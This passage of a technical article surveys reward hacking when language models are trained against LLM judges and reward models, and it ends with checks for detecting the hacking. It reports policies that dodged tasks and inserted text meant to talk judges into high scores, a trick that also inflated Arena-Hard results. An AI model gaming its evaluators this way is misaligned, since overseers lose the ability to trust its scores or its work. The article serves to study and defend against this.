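Agreement with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers didn't predict these outcomes (100 would be perfect agreement):

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Gold-standard scores late in training |
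|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | High |

The 4B judge agreed with the gold-standard judge less than either 14B judge did, but its policies ended with far better gold-standard scores.

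### High scores for bad answers

Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that the answers consistently avoided the task and included text meant to convince a judge that they deserved a high score. The gold-standard judge's prompt already included an instruction to penalise answers crafted to win high scores, and rewriting the prompt several times didn't help.

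The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses different prompts, pairwise comparisons and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). A policy trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to write as well as o3, so these scores should have raised suspicion.

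A second judge and a second scoring format both missed a problem that was obvious to anyone who read the answers. But both judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, are OpenAI models. Another developer's judge might have done better, but the paper gives no Arena-Hard results from one. The policies trained from two Qwen models also did less well on the benchmark, so such tricks don't always transfer.

### Written feedback against scores alone

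Learning from a stronger judge's written reasoning also mattered in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert and gave each story a written critique and a score out of 100. One reward model learned to predict only the score, while another learned to write the critique and then the score. Both had the same amount of data, including fresh examples from the policy at regular intervals.

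Policies over-optimised the score-only model within 200 steps, and again after every update to it. Training against the critique-writing model raised the scores the expert gave by about 39 points, as much as training directly on those scores. Training against reward models that learned from the expert's written feedback achieved about 80% of this gain with far less data, whether or not the models were also trained on its scores.

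Comparing the critique-writing model with the score-only model doesn't isolate the effect of written feedback, because only the critique-writing model reasons before each score. Each method also had only one or two runs. A bigger worry is that the same expert supplied the training data and measured success. If the policy had learned to fool the expert, as Liu and colleagues' policy did, the result would have looked just as good.

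### Does a maximum score help?

A judge score has a maximum, which limits how much reward an answer can get from a flaw in the judge. In the example above, the worthless answer scores 1.00 and makes up 0.5% of the best policy's answers at $\beta=0.1$. If the reward were unbounded and the same answer got 3.00, it would make up nearly all of the best policy's answers.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a stronger version of this argument. If a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors aren't very rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying very close to the reference policy and performing no better. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's answers mistakenly gets a reward of 1,000. Raising that share to one in a hundred adds 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference policy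 of only 0.08. If no reward could exceed 1, the same change would add at most 0.01.

A bounded reward rules out this extreme case. The case may be uncommon, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed.

The main objection is that a bounded score can be wrong even at its maximum. The policies trained against non-reasoning judges reached 9 out of 9 while getting worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an even clearer case, in which the verifier can only accept or reject. GRPO raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The verifier already accepted many of the starting policy's wrong answers, so the result shows how fast training can spread a known flaw. Each run used only 320 answers.

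The maximum score also limits the best policy only when training includes a KL penalty. The limit on how much more probable an answer can become disappears as the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, and Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main runs.

GRPO weakens the protection further by standardising the scores. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents doing simulated household tasks a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. This reward could add at most 0.1 per attempt, compared with 10 for completing the task. But when every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining variation could come from the extra reward, and standardising then cancelled its small weight. The agents learned to make their observations predictable and stopped completing tasks. Wang tried three weights from 0.01 to 0.1, and the final success rate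 was 1% or less with each. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents succeeded as often as those without the extra reward. This is one researcher's work on agents, but the weight cancels in the same way for any small reward that supplies most of a group's variation.

### Passing a reward through a sigmoid

An explicit reward model's output has no maximum, but a developer can set one by applying a sigmoid. The reward's level is arbitrary for each prompt, so the sigmoid could flatten the wrong part of the range unless the developer first subtracts a reference value for that prompt.

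Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this and then take a logarithm:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Suppose one answer beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only about 1.01. In experiments, the transformed reward gave better policies at every distance from the starting policy, according to two evaluation models that hadn't supplied the reward. Neither centring nor the log-sigmoid helped on its own.

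The log-sigmoid has a maximum of 0 but no minimum. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the plain sigmoid, $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer beats a reference answer. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and used a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, as the evaluation judge:

| Reward used in training | Length-adjusted win rate against the starting policy | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
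|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean, so the ceiling rose along with the policy's rewards. Rescaling did nearly as well as the sigmoid at first, but its win rate declined during a second pass through the data, while the sigmoid's held up. The sigmoid helped mainly by keeping the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. It did little to improve the best checkpoint.

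The sigmoid helped less with GRPO than with PPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did slightly better (84% against 81%). Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid mainly stabilises the critic, a second model that PPO trains to predict rewards and GRPO doesn't use.

Standardising probably matters too. If four answers have centred rewards of 6, 7, 8 and 9, the sigmoid puts them within 0.0024 of one another, but GRPO then standardises them to advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. Without the sigmoid, the advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The sigmoid therefore lowers the best answer's advantage without shrinking the update as a whole.

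There is little reason to apply a sigmoid to judge scores, because they already have a maximum. The sigmoid is also almost a straight line between −1 and 1, so on scores rescaled to that range it mostly divides the differences by four.

### What to check during and after training

1. For the regular checks on a fixed set of prompts, use a separate evaluation judge, preferably one from another developer and with no connection to the training judge's labels. Ye and Benton checked about 100 answers every 50 steps in some of their runs and updated the reward model when the expert's scores fell, because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. If the evaluation judge also chooses the checkpoint, use something else for the final test.
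2. Have people rate a sample without seeing the scores. If 5% of answers share a flaw, 60 random answers have a 95% chance of including at least one. Add some of the highest-scoring answers, where a flaw is most likely to appear. Fu and colleagues had two of the authors rate 200 comparisons. They agreed with the evaluation judge about 75% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. But all the comparisons came from runs with the sigmoid, so this doesn't show how well the judge handles the failures that raw rewards produce.
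3. Try another scoring format. After training on pointwise scores, compare the policy's answers with the starting policy's in both orders, or ask only whether each answer does what the prompt requested. Where possible, include something a program can test, such as whether code runs. Changing the format is cheap, but it can miss the same flaw, so it doesn't replace reading answers.
4. Log the KL divergence from the reference policy beside both judges' scores, even if training uses no KL penalty. Plotting the scores against this distance makes runs with different settings easier to compare, and a sudden jump in either is a good reason to read some answers. The average can hide rare failures. In the example with a KL divergence of 0.08, the bad answer had become 10,000 times as probable. It is therefore worth logging the largest log ratios for individual answers and reading those answers first.
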